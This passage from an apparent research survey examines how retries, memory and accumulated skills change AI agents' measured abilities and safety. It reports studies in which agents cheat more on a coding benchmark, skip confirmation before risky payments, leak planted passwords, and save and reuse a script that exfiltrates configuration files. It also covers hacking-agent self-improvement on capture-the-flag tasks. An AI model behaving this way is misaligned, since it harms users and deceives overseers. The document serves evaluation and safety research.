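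Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, used public records of 10,000 attempts at each problem by two Llama 3 models to examine how much a limited number of attempts can establish. On one school mathematics problem, the larger model succeeded 13 times in 10,000. An agent with that success rate would have about a 98 per cent chance of failing all of 16 attempts, but a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

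Singh and Singh prove that testing an agent n times per task generally cannot show how often it would succeed if given more attempts, however many tasks the testers include. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest and lowest possible failure rates at 1,000 attempts differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best case they examined and more than 2,600 in the worst. Researchers can narrow the range by assuming how difficulty is distributed across tasks, but then their forecast depends on that assumption. Testers worried about an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts therefore can't rely on 16 attempts per task.

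### Reflexion and the first evidence for memory

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early method for learning from failure. After each failed attempt, the model wrote a short account of what went wrong, and the next attempt began with up to three of these accounts in its context.

Reflexion tested its agent on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as finding a mug and examining it under a lamp. Over 12 rounds, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks. The agent that simply started again stopped improving after six or seven rounds, the kind of plateau that occurs when some tasks are harder than others.

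On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the reflections didn't help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds. They thought the agent needed to try more varied searches than its reflections suggested. Reflection also needed a reliable sign of failure. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60 per cent without reflection and 68 per cent when it reflected with test results. When it reflected without running tests, it solved 52 per cent, because it kept changing programs without knowing whether they were wrong.

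### A controlled comparison on Python bugs

Coding agents have improved greatly since 2023, and *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test with newer models. An agent built on the small model GPT-5.4 mini made six attempts at each of 75 real bugs in Python projects and failed 181 times. Ye and colleagues then retried each failure five times from the original code, giving the agent different information each time.

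| What the agent could read on the retry | Failures fixed | Gain over a plain retry (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the failed attempt (plain retry) | 29.8% | none | none |
| Shortened transcript of the attempt | 39.2% | +9.4 | −0.5 to +18.9 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | +7.2 | −2.3 to +17.4 |
| Automatic digest of the test errors | 35.4% | +5.5 | −1.2 to +12.8 |
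| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | +9.9 | +1.5 to +19.1 |

A plain retry fixed nearly a third of the failures, so a single failed attempt was poor evidence that the agent couldn't fix a bug. Memory added another 5.5 to 9.9 points across four comparisons. One of the confidence intervals excludes zero, but none of the gains was statistically significant after Ye and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of almost 20 points.

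Ye and colleagues might have reached a more confident conclusion if they had stopped after 46 of the 75 bugs, when the transcript seemed to add a statistically significant 18.6 points. The other 29 bugs showed no gain. They estimate that reliably detecting a 7-point gain would take 106 to 210 bugs that the agent sometimes fails to fix, but they had only 52.

Memory seems mainly to have made the agent less likely to give up. In 31 per cent of plain retries, it changed no source code, sometimes declaring the job done immediately. With the transcript, this fell to 14 per cent. When the agent edited something, it nearly always chose the right file, with or without memory. The harness allowed only eight responses per attempt, so a higher limit might have reduced the difference.

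To test whether the agent only needed to know that it had failed, Ye and colleagues told it about the failure and gave it no other information, which made no significant difference. In that follow-up, the agent fixed 12.2 points more failures with the transcript than with the notice alone (interval 4.2 to 20.0), the only significant result among 12 planned comparisons. The larger GPT-5.4 also did better with the transcript than with the notice, but the result was too imprecise to be significant.

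Some of the extra fixes were flawed. Ye and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests on the repaired code. They found that 3 of the 54 successful plain retries failed another test that the official fix passes, compared with 11 of the 71 successful retries that had seen the transcript. Seeing the earlier test output may have led the agent to write patches aimed at the visible tests. If patches that fail other tests don't count as fixes, the gain from the transcript falls from 9.4 to 5.0 points, while the gain from the lesson stays at 7.2.

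Whether the agent fixed a bug depended more on the bug than on the memory condition. Of the 181 failures, it fixed 17 under all five conditions and 63 under none. Five attempts are too few to show that it could not fix those 63, but one round of remembering did not make them easy to fix.

### Larger gains from informative feedback

Other experiments found much larger effects when the agent received better information between attempts. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), small open models retried long tasks they had failed. On the second attempt, they solved 2 to 3 per cent without memory and 22 to 40 per cent with helpful memory. An agent's own account of its failure may be less useful than the memory provided in that test.

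In *Seq@K* (2026), models made up to five attempts at each task. On one set of 28 tasks, no model solved more than about 14 per cent with independent attempts, but Opus 4.7 solved 50 per cent when it received feedback after each failure. The invented agents in the first table illustrate the same difference, although in *Seq@K* the feedback came from outside the agent.

Learning can also take longer than most tests last. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a Claude agent with memory worked on ten financial tasks and received a graded report after every session. It eventually passed all ten, but each took at least 12 sessions and the median was 34.5, so testers who stopped after ten sessions would have recorded that it failed every task. Luck probably doesn't explain the passes, because the agent's work improved along the way. On the median task, it failed 6.3 of the 15 essential checks per session over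 the first five sessions and 2.6 over the last five before it passed. On three of the shorter runs, however, it passed suddenly without improving first.

### Remembering the wrong lesson

A record of failure is less useful if the agent has misunderstood why it failed. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle game in which the player moves screws between a few holes to release wooden boards. A screw that releases nothing still takes up a hole, and once every hole is full the level is lost. The game then stops accepting moves without indicating that the level is lost.

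Zhang and colleagues tested agents based on three GPT-5.6 models. After an agent lost, they restarted the level and gave the agent either no memory, its full history or its own summary of the failure. None of the 126 retries completed the level. In 79 per cent of them, the agent reached the same dead end as before, even though memory usually changed its first move.

The summaries help explain this. All 24 gave missing information or problems such as unregistered clicks as the cause of the failure. None mentioned that the holes had run out, and 15 included advice to resume the failed plan. An agent that followed this advice would be like the third invented agent, whose memory lowers its chances.

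Because no agent finished the level under any condition, the experiment can't show whether memory would help on a level that an agent sometimes completes. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that an agent can't complete a level. On another level of the same game, GPT-6 Astra, which could also write code, hit the same kind of dead end in its first five attempts and then succeeded on the eighth. A human player needed three attempts.

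### Repeated attempts at hacking

For inability claims, the most relevant experiments concern hacking, where an attacker may be able to keep trying. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, list five ways to improve a hacking agent without outside expertise or a stronger model:

- run it several times on the same task
- allow it more steps in each attempt
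- have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- fine-tune the model on its own successful runs
- have the model redesign the agent's workflow

Which of these an attacker can use depends on the target. A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts, as when a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. A non-stateful target, such as a program that the attacker has copied to their own computer, can return to the same condition before each attempt. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets one attempt at a stateful target, so improvements have to come from preparation. With a non-stateful target, the attacker can retry until their money runs out.

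The imagined attacker could use one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, for eight hours, at a total cost of less than $36. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model that is now old, and was tested on 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high school students. The unimproved agent solved 58 per cent of them in one attempt. Within the budget, the best method raised this by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to at least 81 per cent.

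Part of this gain comes from the extra attempts, because the starting figure allows only one. But the model did better when it rewrote its instructions after each failure than when it made the same number of fresh attempts, so the failures provided useful information. Fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successful runs also improved its results on challenges it had not practised. Training for longer made its attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

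Wei and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier assessments, including ones by Anthropic and OpenAI. Some allowed up to 30 attempts per task, but none let the agent revise its instructions after failing. They recommend that testers keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and that testers show it has stopped.

A later experiment suggests that making more fresh attempts may not be enough to match an agent that revises itself after failures. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on three sets of practice hacking tasks, comparing up to 16 fresh attempts at each target with up to 16 attempts by a self-revising agent. Going from 4 to 16 fresh attempts raised the average success rate by only 1.4 points. The self-revising agent scored 13.6 points higher than the agent that made 16 fresh attempts, and it did better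 in all 16 combinations of model and test setting, by 5.0 to 39.3 points.

Some of those differences are small in absolute terms. Two of the three sets had only 33 and 40 targets, and 5 points on the 40-target set is two extra targets. The direction was the same every time, though. A tester who saw the score level off after four fresh attempts might reasonably have mistaken it for the limit of what these models could do.

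Notes alone gave less consistent results. Fan and colleagues also ran ACE, the playbook method, for 16 rounds on each target with the model Kimi-K2.5. It solved more of the first set than fresh attempts did (43.2 against 39.6 per cent) and more of a set based on real software flaws (27.5 against 20.0 per cent), but less of the penetration-testing set (54.5 against 60.6 per cent). The last two differences amount to two or three targets each. The self-revising agent beat ACE on all three sets, so an agent that can change its own harness may gain more from a failure than one that can only write notes about it.

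## How is the gain from accumulated experience measured?

An agent that retries a task has already seen it, but most of a deployed agent's work is new and resembles work it has done before. Ordinary benchmarks cannot show whether the agent gets better at this kind of work. A typical benchmark is a list of separate tasks, and before each one the harness restores the files, clears the context and deletes any notes. This keeps task order from affecting the score and lets other people repeat the result, but the agent starts the last task with no more experience than it had at the first.

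To measure what an agent gains from experience, testers need a sequence of related tasks and a second run of the same system without its memory. Running a benchmark without resetting the agent between tasks would not be enough, because benchmark designers usually choose tasks that differ from one another, which leaves the agent little to carry over. A rising score could also mean only that the later tasks were easier.

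### Six tasks with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six such sequences, with 301 problems in all. Each has a hidden structure that stays useful throughout and that a model could not have learned in training. The disease and the furniture shop, for example, are fictional.

| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn along the way |
|---|---|---|
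| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels are in use, including ones that are silent for now |
| Estimating survival from a disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five differently designed studies |
| Querying a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits |
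| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow by product and city |

Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that the work was realistic and that remembering earlier problems would help with later ones.

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. It can send the database up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. Asawa and colleagues gave the columns cryptic names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that has worked out these conventions can count the verified purchases of electronics with one query, while an agent without memory needs two or three. A correct answer earns

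reward = 1 − (queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer earns nothing.

After question 20, the database changes as if its owner had moved it to a new system. A second price column appears beside the old one, some dates disappear, and a table that the agent may have used loses rows and gets a new name. An agent that relies on its old notes will keep reading outdated prices.

### Gain and normalised gain

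Asawa and colleagues run each system on the same problems in two ways. In the stateful run, the agent keeps its history or notes from one problem to the next. In the stateless run, it starts each problem with nothing. The gain on problem t is the difference between the two rewards:

g(t) = r_stateful(t) − r_stateless(t)

One way to measure the gain is to run an agent on the same problem with and without its accumulated experience, then subtract the second reward from the first. The problem is equally hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose an agent answers a database question with 3 queries when it has its notes and with 9 when it doesn't. If it earns a reward of 0.8 with the notes and 0.4 without them, the gain is 0.4.

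The six tasks have different scales, since poker pays in chips and the database task in saved queries. To combine them, Asawa and colleagues use the normalised gain, the measure that Li and colleagues applied to skill files, which divides the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (R_stateful − R_stateless) / (R_max − R_stateless)

R is the average reward over the sequence, and R_max is the best possible average. In the example, the normalised gain is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67 per cent. In the real test, the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged about 0.551 on the database task with its history and 0.205 without it, so its normalised gain was 0.346 / 0.795, or 43.6 per cent.

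No agent could score 100 per cent on the database task, because the maximum assumes that it answers every question, including the first, without any queries. The reward also combines speed with success, so an agent that once needed ten queries for a correct answer and now needs two has a large gain even if it can't answer any new questions. Someone checking a claim that an agent can't do something would need to count the problems it solves only with its accumulated experience.

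### What the systems gained

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory system. They ran 11 of them five times on each task, shuffling the problems where the task allowed it. They ran the twelfth, OpenAI's Codex, mostly once because of its cost. The simplest approach, keeping the full history in context, did best. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard later revised some of the figures. The table gives both the original and revised figures for the systems that ran on Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, except Codex.

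| Memory system | Model | Normalised gain, paper | Normalised gain, leaderboard | Cost of one pass through all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
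| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepad and for ACE, which gained little and cost the most. But they ran Mem0 and ACE only on GPT-5.4, where Mem0 did as well as full history in the paper and slightly better on the leaderboard. The 95 per cent interval for full history with GPT-5.4 is also wide, at 9.1 points either way, and it leaves out some of the noise because they ran each stateless baseline only once.

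The sequences contain only 12 to 120 problems, which favours keeping the full history in context. An agent that worked for a year would have far too much history for that and would need some kind of summary or search.

The averages combine very different results. Claude Code had a normalised gain of 65.1 per cent in sales forecasting, where it could save data and prediction programs from year to year. Most systems gained little or nothing from earlier patient studies. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 1.0 big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand with a notepad, compared with 2.6 without one. Testing it only with a warm memory would have underestimated its poker ability.

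### Early mistakes that persist

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief early and keep it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An agent can also fail to use a correct belief. At the fifteenth dataset in the survival task, one agent had to give estimates for 36 groups of patients. It dismissed 28 of them as belonging to "a different study schema", although earlier studies had included the variables that defined them and its notes contained relevant information. It then gave all 28 groups the same estimate and scored close to zero.

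In another case, an agent changed its mind too readily. After a sales forecast scored 0.945, the agent decided it had overestimated sales of a certain bed in New York and forecast no growth for five years. The next score was 0.936, so it decided it had underestimated them and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year. Each time, the feedback was a single score for all 75 forecasts, which didn't show which products' forecasts were wrong.

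### Newer models

The models in these tests are now old, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026. More recent evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which has agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to win.

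In the version described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays the game ten times and takes notes. Its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of its last two games. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the score from a separate run in which the agent plays only twice and knows that both games count. Both scores come from the better of two games, so the longer run gets no advantage from having more chances to be lucky.

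Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced the benchmark in July and found no improvement with practice. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives (about 24 per cent of the total) with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch AI attributes the change to better note-taking by the models.

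The measured gain depends on how well the harness supports the agent. Long games fill the context window, so the harness replaces older material with a summary once the window reaches a level that Epoch AI chose. Summarising earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Either change is worth more than two objectives, about as much as most models gained from practice. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to know how well models manage notes by themselves. That is sensible for comparing products, though the auditors' suggestion is better suited to finding the most that an agent could gain.

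A single instruction can greatly change what an agent keeps. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* describes a test of GPT-6 Luna on a stream of small puzzles, each of which returns later with a new input. When the agents chose for themselves what to save, their notes reduced the budget used on return visits by at most 1.7 points. When researchers told them to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, memory saved between 17 and 62 per cent of the part of the budget that learning could save. Elicitation therefore has to cover how an agent writes its notes as well as how it solves the test tasks.

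Epoch AI also banned one card from the game after GPT-6 Astra found a way to use it to avoid much of the difficulty. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full value. The ban gives a better measure of general learning, but a tester checking a claim that an agent can't do something would want to allow such shortcuts, because an agent that finds one in deployment can write it down and reuse it.

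### Learning, forgetting and using a lesson elsewhere

A single gain figure can hide whether an agent has improved at one kind of work, kept its earlier skills, or learned something it can use elsewhere. Researchers call the ability to learn from new tasks plasticity, and the ability to keep earlier skills stability. Generalisation is success on tasks unlike the ones the agent practised. Suppose practice raises the share of spreadsheet tasks an agent solves from 30 to 50 per cent, a plasticity gain of 20 points. If that score falls to 45 per cent after a month of work on contracts, the agent has lost 5 points of stability. If the spreadsheet practice raises its score on database tasks from 20 to 24 per cent, it has generalised a little.

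Papers define plasticity differently. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark of software problems, measures it as the average success rate on each task just after the agent has worked on it, which includes anything the agent could already do. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) counts only the improvement. Asawa and colleagues divide their gain into stability, the gain on the first problem after conditions change (such as a new poker opponent), and plasticity, the gain on the problems that follow. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so they learned within each set of conditions but carried little to the next.

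In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied how much the choice of tasks affects these measures. They tested several memory designs on sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks built so that an agent could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or methods, and on ordinary sequences with no guarantee that earlier work would be useful. One of the designs was their own, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones.

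The memory designs differed little on the ordinary sequences but showed clear differences in plasticity on the controlled ones. On ordinary sequences and on separate held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. Someone who tested an agent after a random mixture of tasks could conclude that it hardly learns, even though it would have learned a good deal from a better-chosen history. Similarly, practice with skill libraries often helped on repeated tasks but much less on new ones.

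### Designing a warm-start test

A cold start begins with empty stored state. To find out what an agent might be able to do after months of use, testers need a warm start, which begins with stored state from earlier work. They could build one in five steps:

1. Give the agent a long run of realistic jobs, using the model, harness and memory system that customers will use.
2. Save a copy of its stored state at several ages, such as after 50, 200 and 800 jobs.
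3. Give every copy, and an agent with empty memory, the same proxy tasks, called probes here.
4. Restore the saved copy after each attempt, so that nothing from one probe reaches another.
5. Compare the highest score at any age with the danger threshold.

Testing an agent at several points as it accumulates experience matters because its memory can get worse as well as better. In the AppWorld experiment with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a single rewrite of the notes lowered accuracy from 3 percentage points above the no-memory score to almost 7 below it. If the developer also updates the model's weights, each saved copy of the memory has to be tested with the weights from the same date.

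In *AlphaDiana* (2026), agents built a memory while working on the 2025 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and could read but not change it while working on the 2026 problems. The comparison agents had no memory and no instructions about using one, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the memory and the instructions. To isolate the effect of the memory, testers would give the comparison agents the same instructions and an empty memory folder.

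*Magnolia* (2026) tested a computational chemistry agent with its memory, without it, and with the decisive facts pasted into its prompt. Given those facts, the agent passed, on all four tasks, the checks that separated the other conditions, so it had failed without memory because it lacked facts about the project, not because it couldn't reason about chemistry. A claim that an agent can't do a task looks strong if the agent fails even when given every relevant fact. If it succeeds with those facts, the claim depends on how likely the agent is to collect them.

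Invented results for an agent that maintains computer networks illustrate how the comparisons relate to each other. The probes are hacking exercises, and the danger threshold is 30 per cent.

| What the agent starts with | Probes solved |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | 10% |
| Memory after 50 jobs | 14% |
| Memory after 200 jobs | 22% |
| Memory after 800 jobs | 18% |
| Empty memory, with the key facts in the prompt | 40% |

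The margin is 20 points in a cold-start test but only 8 for the best warm copy. After 200 jobs, the agent solves more than twice as many probes as it did at first, yet its normalised gain is just 13 per cent, because it gained 12 of the 90 points available. The last row shows that the claim would fail if the agent learned the key facts. Testers could check for this by reading its notes.

Agents in use also get new tools, which can interact with memory. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents as their harness (their set of tools, skills and helper agents) grows, both with and without accumulated experience. Even without experience, a larger harness made some agents worse at tasks they had solved before, by as much as 34.7 per cent on one measure. Testers who update the harness and add memory at the same time cannot tell which caused a change in the score, and one effect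 could hide the other.

### The order of the work

The order of tasks can affect how useful an agent's memory becomes. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks came together and 39.6 when they came in random order. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3. Waiting to store new records until there were five of the same kind recovered about 45 per cent of the difference for GPT-4o-mini and 65 per cent for the DeepSeek model.

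Averaging over shuffled task orders, as Asawa and colleagues do, gives a fair estimate of the gain for a typical user. It can understate what a malicious user could achieve by choosing the order, for example by starting with easy exercises and building up to the dangerous one. Testers could therefore build one history from ordinary work and another from deliberate training. They should also let the agent discard changes that make it worse if the real product does so. Wang (2026) found in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that repeated improvements to an agent built on one another only when the process checked for changes that made the agent worse.

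### Leaks and false gains

An agent that can write to its memory during a probe may save the answer and use it the next time the probe comes up. Step 4 prevents this, but answers can also get in earlier, when a job in the history is nearly the same as a probe. The agent would then get credit for remembering a solution. Testers can remove jobs that contain a probe's answer and keep other related jobs, because a real agent would learn from related work. They can also report the scores for familiar and unfamiliar probes separately.

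A poor choice of test tasks can also create a false gain. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and testers keep the 50 or so that it failed in one run. Its recorded score without memory on those tasks is zero, but it would solve about half of them on another attempt, so a useless memory would appear to add about 50 points. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents with memories built from the real histories of software projects, avoids this by measuring the score without memory in three runs that weren't used to choose the tasks.

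### Invented histories and the cost of long ones

Real logs of people's work contain private information, and a new product has no logs yet, so testers will often have to invent them. Models asked to write tasks tend to include details that real people leave out. The instructions for generating tasks in *DAEDALUS* (2026) call for one to three short sentences that state a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. An agent that practises on overly detailed requests may learn less about finding information for itself, in which case the test would understate its gain.

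Invented histories can also contain patterns typical of the model that wrote them. One check is to repeat the test with material from a different source. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports retesting the same six memory systems on a second set of 40 episodes, with new kinds of facts and dialogue from a different model.

Building long histories takes a lot of work. In the network example, suppose the testers build three separate histories, because two agents given the same jobs can write quite different notes. They would have nine warm copies and one cold one. Five attempts at each of 40 probes would make 2,000 attempts in total, against 200 for a cold-start test, and the agent would also have to do 2,400 jobs to build the histories. Automated tests of this size may be affordable, since one pass through the 301 problems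 of Continual Learning Bench cost between $8 and $63. Exercises with human experts, such as Anthropic's 16-hour planning test, would be much harder to repeat for ten copies. Testers might run automated probes first and give the experts only the copy that scored highest.

### Warm starts in tests of dangerous abilities

Two published hacking experiments tested partial warm starts. Chacko and colleagues gave an agent lessons from earlier sessions, and Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own successful runs. Neither experiment built up an agent's stored state over a long history or compared copies with histories of different lengths.

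Developers also make inability claims about AI research, where tests are getting closer to measuring the gain from experience. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent works through a series of machine-learning research tasks, forming ideas, running code and choosing a final solution within a fixed budget. The researchers measure how its earlier work changes where it starts on a new task, what it explores and how good its final solution is. An agent that starts closer to the same result but explores the same options has mainly saved time. If it finds better solutions on the same budget, it has gained something that a cold-start test would miss.

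## Does accumulated experience change how safely an agent behaves?

An agent's notes and skills can change its conduct as well as its ability. Ability is what an agent can do when it tries, and conduct is what it does when someone makes a harmful request or a job calls for caution. If an agent becomes more willing to attempt a harmful task but still fails at it, that doesn't disprove a claim that it cannot do the task.

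Test scores can blur this distinction, because an agent that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Suppose testers give an agent 20 hacking probes without removing its refusals. It refuses 12 and solves 2 of the other 8. After three months of ordinary work, it refuses only 4 and solves 4 of the other 16. Its score has risen from 10 to 20 per cent, but both times it solved a quarter of the probes it attempted. If the refused probes were no harder than the rest, the agent is no better at hacking, and the first test understated what it could do. Testers who compare cold and warm starts therefore need to count refusals and failures separately.

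Weight updates can wear down a model's refusals, and notes and skills can have a similar effect while the weights stay the same.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had seven models save experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than before, on two sets of web tasks and one of household tasks. On one of the web sets, the share carried out rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer prompts did not explain the change. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o carried out 51 per cent of the requests with its saved experience, but only 38 per cent when the same amount of extra text described its general instructions.

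Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the saved steps had encouraged the agent to carry on with the task. But in 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. This gain in ability appeared in the results as a decline in safety.

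Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models skills for ordinary work. They recorded separately whether an agent took any prohibited action and whether it completed the harm. The models' success on harmless tasks rose by 10.3 points on average. The share of harmful requests on which they took a prohibited action also rose by 10.3 points, and the share on which they completed the harm rose by 6.1. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone, but the same agent, given general instructions for household tasks, recognised the danger and switched the microwave on anyway.

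Adding skills led an agent running Qwen3-30B to take a prohibited action on 50 of the 151 requests it had previously handled safely. It failed to complete the harm in 24 of those 50 cases. Skills that matched the request had a larger effect than skills chosen at random, and removing the step-by-step procedures reduced the effect. Such procedures can serve harmful requests too, since instructions for publishing a web page work equally well for a fraudulent page.

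Newer models can react far more strongly to their own notes. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agent noted this. In a later session, it faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as making a large payment to an unverified account, where a quick check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1 per cent of the time. With them, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 per cent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task, though neither model needed a new ability to do so.

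Part of the problem lies in how agents word their notes. Let c₀ be the situation in which skipping a check is safe, and x the situation the agent meets next. If the note says "skip the check in c₀" and the agent follows it exactly, no harm results. If it says only "skip the check", the agent does harm in every other situation, so the probability of harm rises from zero to

P(x ≠ c₀)

A model judged 93 per cent of 599 such notes to be broader than the user's instruction. But the wording is only part of the explanation, because full transcripts of the original session, which kept its context, also raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60 per cent. The breadth of a note also didn't reliably predict how often the agent misused it, so a developer can't judge the risk just by reading the notes.

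Liang and colleagues loaded the notes automatically and chose tasks the notes didn't apply to, so these rates don't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use. The effect also varies between models. Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29 to 74 per cent, but barely affected Fable 5's.

### Asking the same questions as memory grows

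Counting an agent's violations month by month does not show whether its growing memory makes it less safe. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using 1,867 emails from a mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated over time for an email assistant with memory, but also for one without it, partly because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

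To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a fixed set of 40 requests, none of them an attack:

1. They emptied the agent's memory and replayed the first ℓ messages of its history.
2. They froze the memory, so that the agent could read it but not add to it.
3. They gave the agent the 40 requests.
4. They gave the same model the same requests with no memory.
5. They repeated the process with a longer history, adding 200 messages each time.

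Because the requests are the same at every length, a change in the results cannot come from a change in the work. The run without memory identifies requests that would cause a violation anyway. A violation counts as memory-induced, written U = 1, only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. For a set T of requests x, the rate is

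q(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ U(x, ℓ)

If memory causes violations on 12 of the 40 requests, q is 0.3.

The researchers tested eight memory designs on office assistants for an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar and real Enron mailboxes. The rate usually rose as the history grew longer. In the two invented offices, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 for a design that kept only recent messages. The rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, at 0.05 to 0.15. For most designs, the rate still rose when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

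Summaries caused some of the failures. In one case, the agent had summarized two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which appeared in none of the emails.

These rates overstate the risk in everyday use because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused violations in a pilot. A random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The model that judged the answers also raised many false alarms. When a person checked a sample, only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had blamed on memory were real. The judge wrongly flagged 17 per cent of safe answers when the agent had memory and only 5 per cent when it had none, so a longer memory might cause more false alarms. These errors could then contribute to the upward trend, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues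 argue that they do not depend on the length of the memory.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. They planted unique passwords in the files of OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a user's computer, and used software to check whether the passwords leaked. On 20 routine developer jobs, the leak rate rose with the amount of unrelated, harmless memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. Some increases were small. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 0.10 (two jobs in 20) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. No agent flagged what it was doing as unsafe.

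### When an unsafe success becomes a skill

An agent that has been persuaded to do something harmful may save the procedure and repeat it for someone else. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that automatically sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again.

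To measure this, Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks alternated between groups of three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones, and the agent could update its skill library after each group. The last three tasks were harmless and took place in a new session that kept only the library. The researchers recorded whether the library contained an unsafe skill, whether the agent retrieved it, and whether the agent did harm that an agent without the library would not have done.

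The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session and 15 went on to do harm. On average across the combinations, agents did harm on 13.1 per cent of the final tasks. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, this fell to 1.5 per cent. Harmless experience therefore did little damage when the later tasks were also harmless, but Zhao and colleagues found that it did more when the later requests were harmful.

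Learning also raised success on the malicious tasks in 17 combinations. Claude Code, for example, completed 56 per cent of them without learning and 80 per cent with one of the methods. Because the researchers left the model's refusals in place, this rise could reflect fewer refusals, greater ability or both.

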